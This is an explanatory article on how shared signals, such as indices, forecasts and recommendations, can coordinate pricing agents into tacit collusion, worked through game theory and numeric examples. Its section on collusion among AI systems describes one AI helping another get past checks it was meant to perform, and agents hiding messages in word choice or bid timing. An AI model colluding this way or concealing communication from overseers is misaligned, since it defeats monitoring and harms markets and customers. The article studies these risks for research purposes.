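# Tacit collusion among AI agents through shared signals

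## What tacit collusion is and how a shared signal can coordinate agents

Tacit collusion occurs when rivals sustain outcomes better for themselves than competition would give, without an agreement and without communicating. In the usual example, two sellers who have never spoken both charge more than they would if each were trying to win the other's customers. The subject became more pressing once firms began using software to set prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which self-learning pricing programs arrived at high prices with no instruction to do so and no way to communicate.

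The programs in that study could see each other's past prices. Agents (programs that choose their own actions to pursue a set objective) can also coordinate through a signal from outside the group. If several agents observe the same published price index, demand forecast or software recommendation, and each bases its action on it, their actions will move together even though they send each other no messages. Whether this raises anyone's profits depends on what each agent would gain by departing from the shared pattern.

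### Competitive and monopoly prices

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player could do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. The competitive benchmark is the equilibrium price in a pricing game that firms play once. This price can be above cost when products differ a little, because a seller that raises its price slightly keeps some of its customers. A supracompetitive price is any price above the benchmark. The monopoly price is the price that maximises the firms' joint profit.

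*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) sets out both benchmarks for a simple market with zero costs. Each firm sells a − b·p + c·r units, where p is its own price, r is the average price of its rivals, and a is the strength of demand. A firm maximises its own profit by charging (a + c·r)/(2b), and when every firm does so at once, the price is a/(2b − c). Firms maximising joint profit would charge a/(2(b − c)).

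With two firms in this market and a = 12, b = 2 and c = 1, the competitive price is 4 and each firm earns 32. At the monopoly price of 6, each earns 36. But if one firm charges 6, the other does best by charging 4.5, which earns it 40.5 and leaves its rival with 27. The extra profit, 40.5 instead of 36, is the incentive to undercut that any collusion has to overcome.

Researchers often report how far a market has moved towards monopoly on the profit-gain index:

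profit-gain index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit-gain index is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion. If both firms in the example charge 5, each earns 35 and the index is 0.75, although the price is only halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Profit changes little near its peak, so scores based on prices and scores based on profits can differ substantially. In a standard test market for pricing algorithms, two sellers have a unit cost of 1.00, a competitive price of 1.4729 and a monopoly price of 1.9250. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports an average price of 1.6461 in this market, about 38% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Two firms that both charged that price would score roughly 0.57 on the profit-gain index.

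### Explicit and tacit collusion

In explicit collusion, competitors suppress rivalry by communicating or paying each other, as a cartel does. Tacit collusion reaches a similar outcome without such communication or payments. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) remark in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that "tacit coordination" would be a better name for lawyers, because tacit collusion need not involve collusion in the legal sense; courts have their own tests for what counts as an agreement.

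In their explanation, tacit collusion can last because firms meet repeatedly. Suppose two firms sell the same good at the same unit cost. If they meet only once, competition drives the price down to cost and profit to zero. If they meet every period, they can both charge a higher price and split a profit of π, with each firm pricing at cost from then on if the other undercuts. A firm that keeps the higher price earns π/2 every period, while one that undercuts very slightly takes all of π once and nothing afterwards. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a firm puts on a unit of profit next period relative to one today. Keeping the higher price is at least as profitable as undercutting if (π/2)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. With n firms the threshold is 1 − 1/n, so three firms need δ of at least 2/3.

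For many economists, high prices are collusive only if this threat of punishment sustains them. Calvano and colleagues agree, arguing that a supracompetitive price proves little without evidence of a scheme of reward and punishment that keeps firms from cutting it. They cite earlier simulations by Waltman and Kaymak in which programs with no memory of past actions restricted output even more than programs with memory. A program without memory cannot punish anyone, so it more likely failed to learn what was most profitable. High prices can also result from what Calvano and colleagues call "collusion by mistake", which can happen when software ignores competitors while estimating demand and so underestimates how many customers it will lose by raising its price.

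Collusive and non-collusive pricing can differ very little in practice. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated a newer kind of learning program and found that punishment made a one-period deviation unprofitable in 36% of the cases tested. In the other cases, the gain from deviating was typically a few hundredths of a percent. An economist would hesitate to call those cases collusive, even though a customer would not notice the difference.

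None of this explains how firms settle on a particular high price. In the two-firm example, once δ passes 1/2, the firms can sustain any price from cost up to the monopoly level. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory identifies an industry's possible equilibria without predicting which one will emerge, or whether it will be collusive. Rivals who cannot talk therefore have a coordination problem as well as an incentive problem, and a shared signal most obviously helps with coordination.

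### Correlation devices

A common signal is information from outside the agents that all of them observe, in whole or in correlated parts. A correlation device is any source of such signals on which agents can condition their actions. A public signal reaches every agent in the same form, like a coin toss they all watch. Private correlated signals are separate messages, one per agent, drawn from a joint distribution that all agents know. A sunspot is a public signal that has no bearing on costs, demand or payoffs and matters only because agents react to it. A mediator may operate the device, collecting information from agents or sending them signals or recommendations. Information design is the choice of who learns what, and when, to influence self-interested agents.

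The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced the central idea in 1974. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, retell one of his examples. A device picks A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether it picked A, and player 2 learns only whether it picked C. The device doesn't recommend actions, but the players' actions become correlated when each player bases its choice on what it learned. In Aumann's game, this gave both players an expected payoff of 5, more than the 4.67 they could both get in the best Nash equilibrium.

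Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, put the same idea in terms of suggestions. Chance draws a combination of actions and privately suggests to each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player, on seeing its own recommendation, does best to follow it, given that the others follow theirs. Write p for the probability of each combination and u for a player's payoff. Then for every recommended action x and every alternative y,

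Σ p(x, s) · u(x, s) ≥ Σ p(x, s) · u(y, s),

where both sums run over the rivals' possible actions s. This inequality is the obedience condition. (A weaker notion, coarse correlated equilibrium, asks only that no player gain by ignoring the recommendations altogether and committing to one fixed action; it matters for learning programs, whose designers measure "regret" about past choices.)

Forges and Ray explain that a mediator making private recommendations can reproduce any outcome that players reach in equilibrium by reacting to outside events. One can therefore test a price index or a forecast as if it were a mediator, even if nobody designed it to recommend anything, by asking whether each agent would choose the action it has come to associate with each reading. Aumann's 1987 theorem assumes that players start from the same probabilities and that each maximises its expected payoff given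 what it knows, which are strong assumptions for real software. Under them, the players' actions as a whole form a correlated equilibrium, whether or not anyone set out to coordinate them.

### A worked example: hold back or flood

Two sellers each decide whether to hold back supply or flood the market. The payoffs come from a game of "chicken" that Aumann used. Each cell lists seller 1's payoff first.

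| | Seller 2 holds back | Seller 2 floods |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Seller 1 floods** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each seller earns more by doing the opposite of its rival. If the rival holds back, flooding earns 7 and holding back earns 6. If the rival floods, holding back earns 2 and flooding earns 0. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in pure strategies, each with one seller flooding and the other holding back. It also has a third in mixed strategies, where each seller randomises independently. If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back earns 6q + 2(1 − q) on average and flooding earns 7q. These are equal at q = 2/3, where each seller expects to earn 14/3, or about 4.67. Each seller then floods with probability 1/3, so both flood and earn nothing one time in nine.

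A public coin toss prevents that collision. If it lands heads, seller 1 floods and seller 2 holds back, and if it lands tails, they swap. Both results are Nash equilibria, so neither seller has a reason to deviate. But the average payoff is (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5, which is less than the sellers get by randomising separately. The coin also rules out the outcome with the highest total payoff, in which both sellers hold back.

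Private recommendations can do better. A mediator could draw "both hold back" with probability 1/2, each of the two outcomes where only one seller floods with probability 1/4, and "both flood" never. It would then tell each seller only that seller's own part.

| Seller hears | What it can infer about the rival | Payoff from obeying | Payoff from disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flood" | Rival holds back for certain | 7 | 6 |
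| "Hold back" | Rival holds back with probability 2/3, floods with probability 1/3 | (2/3)·6 + (1/3)·2 = 4.67 | (2/3)·7 + (1/3)·0 = 4.67 |

A seller who hears "flood" does strictly better by obeying, and one who hears "hold back" does equally well by obeying or disobeying, so both conditions hold and the scheme is a correlated equilibrium. Each seller's expected payoff is (1/2)·6 + (1/4)·2 + (1/4)·7 = 5.25.

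No symmetric scheme can improve on this. Let h be the probability that both hold back and k the probability of each lopsided outcome. A seller who hears "hold back" will obey only if 6h + 2k ≥ 7h, which means h ≤ 2k. Both sellers can therefore hold back no more often than the two lopsided outcomes occur together, and any chance of both flooding lowers the average payoff. The mediator has to tell some sellers to flood because a seller told to hold back will obey only if the other is likely enough to flood.

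The scheme also depends on secrecy. If the mediator announced the whole draw and it was "both hold back", each seller would know its rival was holding back and would flood, expecting to earn 7. With public signals, the sellers can only alternate among Nash equilibria, and their best equal payoff is 4.67 each.

The 5.25 does not carry straight over to pricing. As a warning, Aumann gives a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and leaves the other with 0. If a coin toss chose which player defected alone, they would average 3 each, but the player chosen to cooperate would earn more by defecting. Private signals do not help either, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does. The pricing market with a = 12 has the same structure if firms can choose only 4 or 6. Cutting to 4 earns 40 rather than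 36 against a rival at 6, and 32 rather than 24 against a rival at 4. In a single round, no signal, public or private, could give a firm a reason to charge 6.

### Four patterns that look alike from outside

Suppose an observer sees two sellers raise their prices on the same morning. Several quite different processes could lie behind it.

The sellers may be reacting to a sunspot, a signal that matters only because each seller expects the others to act on it. For example, two car washes in one town both raise their prices on the first Monday of each month, even though costs and demand are the same as the day before.

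Or they may be reacting to real news about demand. Two hotels read that a large conference is coming and raise their rates for that week, as each would have done without the other. The news has raised the competitive price. In the linear market above, raising *a* from 12 to 15 lifts the competitive price from 4 to 5, so a price of 5 scores 0.75 on the profit-gain index before the news and 0 after it. An investigator with outdated demand figures would mistake ordinary competition for collusion. Forecasts are also hard to interpret because the same forecast can be both real news and a cue to raise prices further than the news justifies.

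Two petrol stations facing each other across a road can tacitly collude without outside information. If each quickly matches the other's price cuts, after a few weeks neither bothers to cut. They are reacting to each other's past prices, which are not a common signal in the sense used here because they come from the sellers themselves. Most writers on algorithms use "tacit collusion" to mean this kind of reaction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines the term by agents' observation of each other's actions. It separately discusses "correlated decision-making at scale", in which many agents act on common signals, and connects it mainly with market instability, so collusion through a common signal falls between the two categories.

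Finally, sellers may act alike because they run the same model. Suppose two landlords on one street ask the same chatbot what to charge for a one-bedroom flat, and both get the same figure. Neither is reacting to the other or to any event. Reid and colleagues call this condition "model monoculture" and associate it with shared blind spots and errors. If the chatbot's figure is too high, both landlords overcharge by mistake.

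Agents can also cooperate because they are alike. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that faces a near-copy of itself in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The agent may cooperate because it reasons that the copy will probably make the same choice. This cooperation would require no signal, memory or threat of punishment.

Real markets can combine these sources of coordination. A software supplier might feed one demand forecast through one model and send the results to competing clients who also watch each other's prices. To separate the effects, a researcher has to change one factor while holding the rest fixed, which is rarely possible with price records alone. For example, the researcher could replace the signal with noise for one seller, hide the rivals' prices, or give one seller a different model.

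### Collusion among AI systems

AI safety researchers use "collusion" more broadly than economists do. Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as "unwanted cooperation between AI systems". They list it as one of three ways groups of AI agents can fail, along with miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to work together) and conflict (agents with different goals fail to work together). Price-fixing is their leading example, but the definition also covers an AI system that helps another get past checks the first was supposed to carry out. The definition requires neither a breach of existing law nor an intention to collude, which is hard to ascribe to a simple trading program. The agents also need not be competitors, since two systems with the same interests can collude in this sense if people did not want them to cooperate. An economist's measure such as the profit-gain index would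 not apply to many of these cases.

Hammond and colleagues also doubt that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion will survive, because it depends on whether the parties communicate, and AI agents may communicate very differently from humans. Reid and colleagues add a category between the two, steganographic collusion, in which agents hide messages in word choice or in the size or timing of a bid. Such a bid is both a market action and a message, so an agent that responds to it is formally only reacting to a rival's action.

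Hammond and colleagues note that two agents' decisions can become correlated only if information passes between the systems that determine those decisions, but that this information can come from a common cause or process as well as from communication. A shared index is one such cause, and shared training is another. Hammond and colleagues add that correlation is necessary but not sufficient for agents to work together, so an empty message log does not rule out collusion, and two prices that move together do not establish it.

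## Game theory: when a common signal can support collusion and when it cannot

In most standard models of price competition, a common signal has several uses for firms that compete repeatedly but little use for firms that compete only once. This is because repetition lets firms sustain prices they would otherwise undercut.

### A single encounter

Suppose two firms see the same public signal and then set their prices once. Each firm knows how the other will respond to the reading, or the odds if the other randomises, so its own price must be a best reply. The prices that follow each reading therefore form a Nash equilibrium of the game without the signal, and the average payoff over many readings is a weighted average of Nash payoffs. In the hold-back-or-flood game, heads selected one equilibrium and tails selected another. If a market has only one Nash equilibrium, the firms behave the same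 way after every reading.

Economists first used "sunspot" for such a signal in studies of whole economies. Cass and Shell (1983), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, asked whether self-fulfilling prophecies can have real effects when everyone has rational expectations. According to *They called it a sunspot*, a history from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Shell took the word from a conversation about Stanley Jevons, a Victorian economist who believed that sunspots drove the business cycle by affecting harvests. Shell used it for something that worked only through beliefs. Such a signal has no effect if consumers agree on its probabilities and can trade in a full set of competitive markets, but it may have one if those conditions fail. Maskin and Tirole (1987), in *Correlated equilibria and sunspots*, found that in a simple economy with a finite horizon, a sunspot produces otherwise impossible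 prices if and only if agents observe it differently.

Private signals can therefore achieve more than public ones, but they too have limits. No correlated equilibrium can include a strictly dominated action, meaning one that gives the player a lower payoff than some other action whatever the rivals do. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is such an action. Having the players commit to the device before hearing its recommendations, as in a coarse correlated equilibrium, would not help there either. Forges and Ray point out that correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide when every player has only two actions.

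Real firms can choose from many prices, and dominance alone rules out few of them. In the linear market from the previous section, each of two firms sells 12 − 2p + r units when it charges p and its rival charges r. The competitive price is 4 and the monopoly price is 6. A price of 6 isn't dominated, because it is the best reply to a rival's price of 12.

A device that both firms obey can still recommend only the competitive price, 4. Let H be the highest price it ever recommends to either firm. A firm told to charge H knows that its rival was told to charge H or less. Its best reply is (12 + r)/4, where r is now the price it expects from the rival, which is at most H. The firm will therefore obey only if H ≤ (12 + H)/4, which means H ≤ 4. The same reasoning about the lowest recommendation, L, gives L ≥ 4, so both must equal 4.

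Neyman proved a much more general result in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997). It concerns games with a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. The linear market has one:

P = 12(p₁ + p₂) − 2(p₁² + p₂²) + p₁p₂.

If firm 1 raises its price from 4 to 6 while firm 2 stays at 4, firm 1's profit falls from 32 to 24 and the potential P falls from 48 to 40. Neyman showed that if payoffs are bounded, each player's set of actions is convex (as a range of prices is) and the potential is smooth and concave, then every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of action profiles that maximise the potential. If the potential is also strictly concave and the action sets are compact, there is only one correlated equilibrium. In the linear market, P has a single peak, where both firms charge 4. It is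 only 36 at the monopoly prices, where the firms' joint profit is highest.

Several textbook markets have this property. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, apply Neyman's theorem to price competition between differentiated products with linear demand, and conclude that talking beforehand would not help the firms either. Liu had already proved in 1996 that firms choosing quantities under linear demand and constant unit costs have a unique correlated equilibrium. Linearity matters more for the method of proof than for the conclusion. Quantity competition has a potential only if demand is linear, as Yildiz (2024) notes in *Potential Games*, but Ui (2008), in *Correlated equilibrium and concave games*, established uniqueness under a weaker condition that does not require a potential.

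When firms sell identical goods, a tiny price cut wins the whole market, so profits change discontinuously with price and Neyman's theorem does not apply. Jann and Schottmüller (2014), in *Correlated equilibria in homogenous good Bertrand competition*, showed that private signals still cannot produce a profit. Suppose a device treats both firms alike and the highest price consumers ever pay is 100. A firm could charge 75 whenever it receives a recommendation between 75 and 100. When both firms receive recommendations in that range, it would always make the sale instead of making it half the time, and it would give up at most a quarter of the price. The same argument works for any highest price above cost, so the price has to fall to cost. The proof assumes that monopoly profit is finite, and it extends to many firms with different costs.

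These results assume that each firm can reconsider after it hears its recommendation. If firms could commit to following a device's recommendations before hearing them, the relevant test would be coarse correlated equilibrium, and some markets would allow higher profits. *Improving Nash by coarse correlation* (2014) identifies a class of two-player games with concave potentials in which such commitment yields strictly higher payoffs than Nash equilibrium, although correlated equilibrium cannot.

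The linear market isn't one of them. Suppose a device makes the firms charge 4 + x and 4 + y. The first firm earns 32 + 4y − 2x² + xy, but would have earned 32 + 4y by charging 4 instead. The two firms' losses from following the device add up to x² + y² + (x − y)², which is positive unless both charge 4. So unless the device always has both firms charge 4, at least one of them would earn more on average by ignoring it and always charging 4. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, found a similar result for a broad class of two-player contests, such as research races. If such a contest has a strict equilibrium in pure strategies, it has no other coarse correlated equilibrium, so the contestants cannot use a device to agree to try less hard.

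### Games with several equilibria

Signals are more useful when rivals could settle on more than one arrangement. Suppose two sellers each choose to serve the north or the south of a city. Each earns 6 if they choose different districts and 2 if they choose the same one. Either way of dividing the city is a Nash equilibrium, because a seller who expects the other to go north earns more by going south. The only difficulty is deciding who goes where.

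If the districts are equally profitable, the sellers could agree once on who sells where. But if the north is worth more, the seller left with the south might prefer to take turns. A public signal such as the calendar can organise the turns, with one seller taking the north in odd-numbered months and the other taking it in even-numbered months. No one has to enforce the rota, because a seller that broke it would face competition from its rival in the same district.

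Whether a signal supports an arrangement can depend on when the players see it. Forges and Ray describe a game in which player 1 first decides whether to enter. If it stays out, both players get 3. If it enters, they play a coordination game in which one gets 7 and the other gets 2, or both get nothing if they fail to coordinate. Suppose a public coin toss decides who gets the 7. If the toss comes after entry, each player expects 4.5 from the coordination game, so player 1 enters. If player 1 could see the result before deciding, it would stay out whenever it was due to receive 2, which would undo the arrangement.

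### Why identical agents need more than a public signal

The odd-and-even rota works only if each seller knows which one it is. Suppose instead that both sellers run the same program, which receives only the public signal and so has no information about which seller it is working for. If the program is deterministic, the sellers always choose the same district as each other and earn 2 each.

Randomising can raise each seller's expected profit, but to no more than 4, however elaborate the signal is. If the program chooses the north with probability r after a given reading, the two copies choose different districts with probability 2r(1 − r), which is at most 1/2. Each seller's expected profit is then 2 + 8r(1 − r). Sellers with names could earn 6. Two copies that also used the same random seed would earn only 2 each, because their choices would always match.

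To take different roles, the copies need some difference between them. It could be a label, such as a registration number, that lets them follow a public announcement like "even numbers go north". A mediator could also send "north" to one and "south" to the other, and each would gain by obeying. Or they could use their own history. If each tosses a fair coin to choose between north and south on the first day, they end up apart half the time, and each can then follow the rule "stay if you were alone, otherwise toss again". They take two days on average to separate, after which they no longer need a signal.

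This limit applies to turn-taking and market division. It doesn't stop identical agents from all raising their prices at once, since they all have the same role in a price rise.

### Repeated competition

In the prisoner's dilemma, a coordinator needs some way to punish defectors. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg compare a weak intermediary, which can only stop coordinating play when someone refuses to take part, with a powerful one, which can direct all the other players against whoever refused. The powerful intermediary can sustain any arrangement that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself against hostile rivals, including cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Firms that meet repeatedly can punish each other in the same way without an intermediary.

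Suppose each firm earns 10 per period when both collude, 18 in a period when it undercuts the other, and 5 when both compete. If they respond to any undercutting by competing for ever, a strategy that economists call grim trigger, colluding is at least as good as undercutting when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 5δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 18 − 13δ, so δ must be at least 8/13, or about 0.615.

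Every firm has to meet this condition, so whether collusion can last depends on the least patient one. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) models two sellers that differ in patience. With the profits above, a seller with δ = 0.9 could not collude with one whose δ was 0.5, because the second would value collusion at 20 and undercutting at 23. In the paper's model, unequal access to market data also raises the patience that collusion requires, since a seller who cannot reliably detect a price cut cannot credibly threaten to punish it.

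If firms are patient enough, they can sustain many prices, and a common signal can help them pick one. A published benchmark of 5.60 in the linear market gives both firms the same price to charge. Without it, one might try 5 and the other 6. For the benchmark price to hold, both would need to expect that departing from it would start a price war.

### When to raise prices

A signal can also help firms move from a low price to a high one. If one firm in the linear market raises its price from 4 to 6 alone, its profit falls from 32 to 24, while its rival's rises to 40. If the rival then followed, the first firm would soon recover its loss. At a discount factor of 0.9, it would lose 8 in one period but gain an extra 4 in every later period, which is worth 36 today. But each firm would rather follow than lead, so both may wait. If both raise their prices in response to the same published announcement,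 neither has to go first.

The announcement doesn't have to be very reliable. Suppose a firm sees it but isn't sure that its rival did, and that both will go back to 4 permanently if they fail to raise their prices together. If the rival raises its price, doing the same is worth 36/(1 − 0.9) = 360, while staying at 4 is worth 40 for one period and 32 thereafter, or 328 in total. If the rival missed the announcement, raising the price costs the firm 8. The firm therefore gains by raising its price to 6 as long as the chance that its rival missed the announcement is below 80%. If the firm were guessing which of 30 days its rival would choose, it would be wrong about 97% of the time, so it would stay at 4.

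### How harshly to punish

Grim trigger works well when firms can see each other's prices. But often they see only an outcome, such as a fall in sales, that could have an innocent cause. Suppose both firms observe whether each period's outcome is good or bad. A bad outcome occurs 10% of the time when both collude and 60% of the time when one undercuts. The profits are still 10, 18 and 5, and δ is 0.9.

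If the firms never punish bad outcomes, each will undercut. If they start a permanent price war after every bad outcome, no one undercuts, but a war begins after ten periods on average even though both firms have behaved. A public coin offers something in between. After a bad outcome, the firms look at a random public signal and start a permanent war with probability x. Let v be a firm's average profit per period, with later periods discounted. While the firms are colluding,

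v = 0.1 · 10 + 0.9 · [(1 − 0.1x) · v + 0.1x · 5],

which gives v = 5 + 0.5/(0.1 + 0.09x). With x = 1, the average profit is 7.63.

Undercutting earns an extra 8 for one period, which adds 0.1 · 8 = 0.8 to the average. It also raises the probability of a bad outcome by 0.5, so it costs 0.9 · 0.5x · (v − 5) in lost future profit. This cost deters undercutting if it is at least 0.8, which requires x to be at least 0.523. At that value, the average profit is 8.40. The certain war was a harsher threat than the firms needed, and it cost them profit whenever demand happened to be weak.

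Both firms have to see the same coin toss. If each tossed its own coin, one would often start a price war while the other was still charging the high price. But the firms could do almost as well without a coin by choosing how long a price war lasts.

| Response to a bad outcome | Average profit while firms collude | Does undercutting pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent war every time | 7.63 | No |
| Permanent war with probability 0.523 | 8.40 | Break-even |
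| Eight-period war every time | 8.31 | No |
| Seven-period war every time | 8.40 | Yes, by a very small amount |

So the public coin is worth only 0.09 per period more than a fixed eight-period war. It lets the firms set the threat exactly, whereas they can adjust the length of a war only in whole periods.

*Dispensing with public randomization* (2021) shows that, in a class of dynamic games, players can replace a sunspot (a public signal unrelated to payoffs, such as a coin flip) with a chance event that affects their payoffs, provided that the event varies continuously. Firms could, for example, use the last decimal places of a published demand index. Confirming that the index carries real information about demand therefore would not rule out its use as a sunspot.

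Better information about cheating would help the firms more than a finer coin. When x is just high enough to deter undercutting, average profit equals

10 − 8 · 0.1/(0.6 − 0.1) = 8.40.

The discount factor does not appear in this formula, so once the firms are patient enough for the scheme to work, more patience does not raise their profit, at least while both firms always follow the same plan. Their profit depends on how well the outcome distinguishes cheating from bad luck.

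Suppose the firms could distinguish very bad outcomes, which occur 2% of the time under collusion and 30% after an undercut, from the rest, which are only mildly bad. If they punished only the very bad outcomes, starting a permanent price war after about 72% of them, their average profit would rise to 9.43. In a 1992 passage quoted in *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), Pearce explained that firms generally do better by severely punishing the outcomes that point most clearly to cheating than by mildly punishing a wide range of outcomes, because a wide range distinguishes good behaviour from bad less well.

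### Market prices as a noisy signal

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) presents the best-known model of this problem. Firms in the model choose how much to produce and cannot see each other's output. They all see the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces but also if demand is weak. The firms hold back output as long as the price stays above a trigger level. When it drops below that level, they produce at the competitive level for several periods and then start colluding again.

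In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms can work this out, but they still have to go through with the price war, because a firm that expected no punishment would overproduce. A price war in the data is therefore poor evidence that collusion has failed, and it may even help sustain collusion.

The market price in this model is only partly a common signal in the sense used here. Its random part comes from outside, but it can reveal cheating only because the firms' own output also affects it. A pure sunspot can help firms decide whether to punish, but it carries no information about what anyone did, so they need another source of information to detect an undercut.

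Awaya and Krishna show that collusion depends heavily on who sees that information. In their model, each firm receives only a noisy private signal, such as its own sales, about what its rivals did. For a given level of patience, the firms' equilibrium payoffs without communication cannot exceed those of an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game, and the approximation gets tighter as monitoring gets worse. In the linear market, where charging 4 is the only coarse correlated equilibrium, firms with very poor monitoring would earn little more than the competitive profit of 32. When Awaya and Krishna let the firms report their signals to each other, the firms can sustain nearly full cooperation under some conditions, because each can check the others' reports against its own signal.

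If all firms instead see the same evidence about past behaviour, Awaya and Krishna note that public communication adds nothing to what they can achieve in equilibria based on public information, provided that they have access to a sunspot (a shared random signal). Rules that only forbid competitors to talk may therefore not be enough to prevent collusion. A publisher that turns scattered sales records into one timely public index could give firms much of what they would otherwise need to tell each other, especially if the index is detailed enough to reveal a price cut.

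### When everyone can see that demand is high

A common forecast of demand can also make collusion harder. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) studied firms that observe demand before they set prices. Undercutting is most tempting in a boom because there are more customers to win and the punishment comes later, when demand may have returned to normal.

Suppose that ordinary periods have the profits used above, 10, 18 and 5, and that booms double them. Ordinary periods and booms are equally likely, independently of the past. A price war lowers each firm's average profit per period from 15 to 7.5, a loss of 7.5. Undercutting gains a firm 8 in an ordinary period and 16 in a boom. A firm will therefore refrain from undercutting in a boom only if 7.5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 16, or δ ≥ 0.681, whereas δ ≥ 0.516 would be enough in an ordinary period.

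If the firms could not see demand in advance, the average gain from undercutting would be 12 and the threshold would be 0.615, as before. An accurate public forecast raises it to 0.681. Firms with δ = 0.65 could collude fully without the forecast but not with it. They need not give up altogether: they could agree on a lower price in booms, so that there was less to gain by undercutting. (A forecast may have other benefits for them that this example leaves out, such as helping them choose the most profitable price for each level of demand.)

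The result depends on booms being temporary. If demand doubled permanently, the gain from undercutting and the cost of a price war would both double, and the threshold would return to 0.615. A forecast of several strong years therefore threatens collusion less than a forecast of one strong month.

*The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, a laboratory study from the US Federal Trade Commission's website, tested both models. It reports that the ability to monitor rivals was a key factor in helping participants collude. Information about demand did not help, and in some cases may have reduced cooperation. The results gave some support to both models, but permanent price wars described the behaviour better than the temporary ones the models are known for. Participants may have used cruder punishments than would be best according to the calculations above.

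### How firms come to read a signal the same way

All these uses of a signal assume that the firms agree on what it means. An index reading of 103 means "charge 6", and tails means "start a price war", only if every firm treats them that way. If one firm raised its price whenever the index was high and the other whenever it was low, they would never raise prices together, and each would lose 8 every time it raised its own. The firms can also always ignore a sunspot together, since none gains by reacting to it alone.

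Aumann recognised a version of this difficulty in Nash equilibrium. One player has a reason to play its part only if it expects the other to do so, and the other will do so only if it expects the same of the first. He thought many people would find this circular. His theorem assumes that players share prior beliefs, including beliefs about one another's choices, and doesn't explain how two firms that have never spoken would come to share them.

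In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling reported asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had made no plans and could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Terminal at noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, which people choose because it stands out and they expect it to stand out to others. As a shared signal, a recommended rent of $1,900 is easy to interpret because it is already a price. A demand forecast is less clear because it may suggest raising prices without suggesting by how much. A coin toss has no obvious meaning for prices. What stands out also depends on shared background. The same number might stand out to two language models trained on similar text, but a simple program that has learned only from its own profits lacks that background.

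Firms could also learn a signal's shared meaning through experience. If one seller in the divided city happened to go north whenever an index rose, the other would earn more by going south at those times, and each would then have a reason to continue, without either having proposed the arrangement. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Potential Games* gives a related formal result, that players in potential games who keep choosing their best reply to recent play converge to a correlated equilibrium. But where the only correlated equilibrium is the competitive one, such learning leads to competition.

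The objection therefore applies most strongly to a new, arbitrary signal and only weakly to a published price recommendation. But even if all the agents interpret the signal in exactly the same way, each still has an incentive to undercut the others.

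## Theory of design: how a third party could choose the signals

A third party that controls what sellers know can make them less tempted to undercut each other without changing their costs or their customers. Economists treat the choice of what to tell sellers as an optimisation problem. The designer assumes that each seller will respond to signals in whatever way is most profitable for it, then looks for the signalling rule that best serves the designer's own aim. A cartel's agent, a software vendor, a platform or a regulator could use this method, each for a different aim.

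### A linear program

In a game with finitely many actions, the designer chooses a probability p for every combination of recommended actions. The designer maximises Σ p·W, where W is the value of a combination to the designer, while meeting the obedience condition for every recommendation and every alternative. The objective and the conditions are sums of probabilities multiplied by known payoffs, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly if the game is small. With two sellers and 20 possible prices for each, there are 400 probabilities and 760 obedience conditions. With ten such sellers, there are about 10 trillion probabilities, so a designer would have to settle for simpler rules.

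In the hold-back-or-flood game, a cartel's agent would set W to the sellers' joint payoff. The solution is the private scheme from the first section, under which each seller earns 5.25 and an average of 0.5 sellers flood the market.

A regulator who wants as much supply as possible must satisfy the same obedience conditions. Its best scheme never tells both sellers to hold back. It picks each of the two outcomes in which only one seller floods with probability 0.4, and the outcome in which both flood with probability 0.2. A seller told to hold back knows that its rival is flooding, so it obeys and earns 2 instead of 0. A seller told to flood expects its rival to hold back with probability 2/3, and earns 4.67 on average whether it obeys or not. On average, 1.2 sellers flood and each seller earns 3.6.

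When demand is uncertain, the recommendations can depend on it. Let q(d) be the probability of demand d. A seller told to play x obeys if, for every alternative y,

Σ q(d) · p(x, s | d) · [u(x, s, d) − u(y, s, d)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the rivals' actions s and the levels of demand d. A rule that meets this condition is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. The problem is still a linear program, but the designer is now also deciding how much each seller learns about demand, because a recommendation reveals something about the demand that prompted it.

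### Less information, more collusion

Suppose two sellers offer an identical good that costs nothing to make. Each period, buyers want either 1 unit or 3 units in total, with equal probability, and will pay up to 10 per unit. The monopoly price is therefore always 10, and monopoly profit is 10 or 30. If either seller undercuts, both price at cost from then on.

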